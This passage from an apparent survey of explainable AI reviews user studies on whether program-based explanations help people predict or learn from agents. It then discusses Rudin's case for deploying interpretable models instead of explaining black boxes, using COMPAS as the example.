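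Tambwekar and Gombolay measured the change in correct answers, weighted by confidence, on a scale from −8 to 8. Compared with the simplified text, the tree improved this score by 2.5 points and the code by 1.4. People with the tree also answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than those with the simplified text. For the code, the researchers report a significant gain only in the confidence-weighted score.

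By contrast, people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the code, and the code as the hardest format to use. One participant called the code "functionally useless". Only 46 of the 231 participants had any computer science experience, and the simplified text did relatively better among those with little. The ratings INTERPRETER received are therefore weak evidence that its programs help people predict an agent.

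The experiment is evidence that code explanations are better than prose ones for prediction, but it doesn't show that code is better than no explanation, because every group received an explanation. The explanations also encoded the car's actual policy, whereas a program recovered from a black box may misrepresent the agent's policy.

Other studies have tested whether learned programs help people do a task themselves. Donald Michie called a system "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned well enough to improve their performance. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Stephen Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated such a system in 2018. Participants couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples, but they could apply a definition that a program had learned.

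Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that such help has limits. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and taught people with explanations based on learned rules. For a win in two moves, the rule is to make two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. In the main comparison, with 29 people in each group, those who received explanations did better on two-move wins than those who only practised (p = 0.028), but no better on one-move wins. The explanations made people worse at three-move wins, which have the longest rules.

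Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if people can understand it and applying it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. The results fit this idea, since anyone can spot a one-move win without a rule. But three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent benefit, partly because many adults already played well.

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, a later study by Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), a system learned programs for finding faults in electrical circuits, and language models explained the programs in plain English. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated the new explanations above templates that had helped people in previous studies. But in the human trial, people who read the new explanations did no better than people who studied alone, which counts against using language models to judge readability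 without checking the results with people. Short explanations by experts did help, but only learners who started out stronger.

Readers may also fail to notice when an explanation is wrong. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants compared explanations of an agent's behavior and could see what the agent did next. They showed no significant preference between explanations with made-up details and those without.

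There is little direct evidence that recovered programs help people. None of these experiments gave people a program recovered from a black box and measured how well they could use it to predict, debug or correct the original.

### Explaining the black box or replacing it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on approximate explanations for decisions such as who gets bail. An explanation that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary. If it matches only 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% of cases are wrong can't trust it in any of them. The user also has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

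An explanation can match a program's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race directly.

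Rudin proposes deploying a readable model from the start. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin accepts that some fields may need a black box, but had not found such a field in work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

Some of the evidence on agents supports this advice. The racing program by Verma and colleagues finished tracks on which the network it was derived from crashed, so it was more useful for driving than for explaining the network. Simpler policies could also perform the tasks in LunarLander and Pong.

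But the advice is for people who can choose which model to deploy. Jha and colleagues write programs that predict what people will do, and people can't be replaced with readable programs. An analyst studying malware can't replace the attacker's code, and someone investigating a crash has to explain the system that was driving at the time. Defendants and journalists can't make a court switch from COMPAS to three rules. Rudin recognizes that companies have little reason to sell such a simple model and sees policy as the only solution. Until the policy changes, outsiders have to choose between an approximate explanation and no explanation.

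In other cases, no readable replacement performs well enough. Seaquest may be one, although the 2025 results from Kohler and colleagues don't prove it, because their small neural networks also failed and a better search might find a readable program that succeeds. Large language models are a clearer case, since nobody has a short program with similar abilities.

An investigator who can query the black box can reduce the danger that Rudin describes. By running the program and the black box on the same input, the investigator can check whether a particular decision is among the 10% that the program gets wrong. Further queries can test the program's reasons. If the program's prediction depends on race, the investigator can change only the recorded race and see whether the black box's output changes. If the black box doesn't receive race as an input, the program's reason is already wrong. Someone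 with only past records can't run these tests. Rudin suggests calling models fitted to such records "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and the name also suits a recovered program whose conditions nobody has tested.
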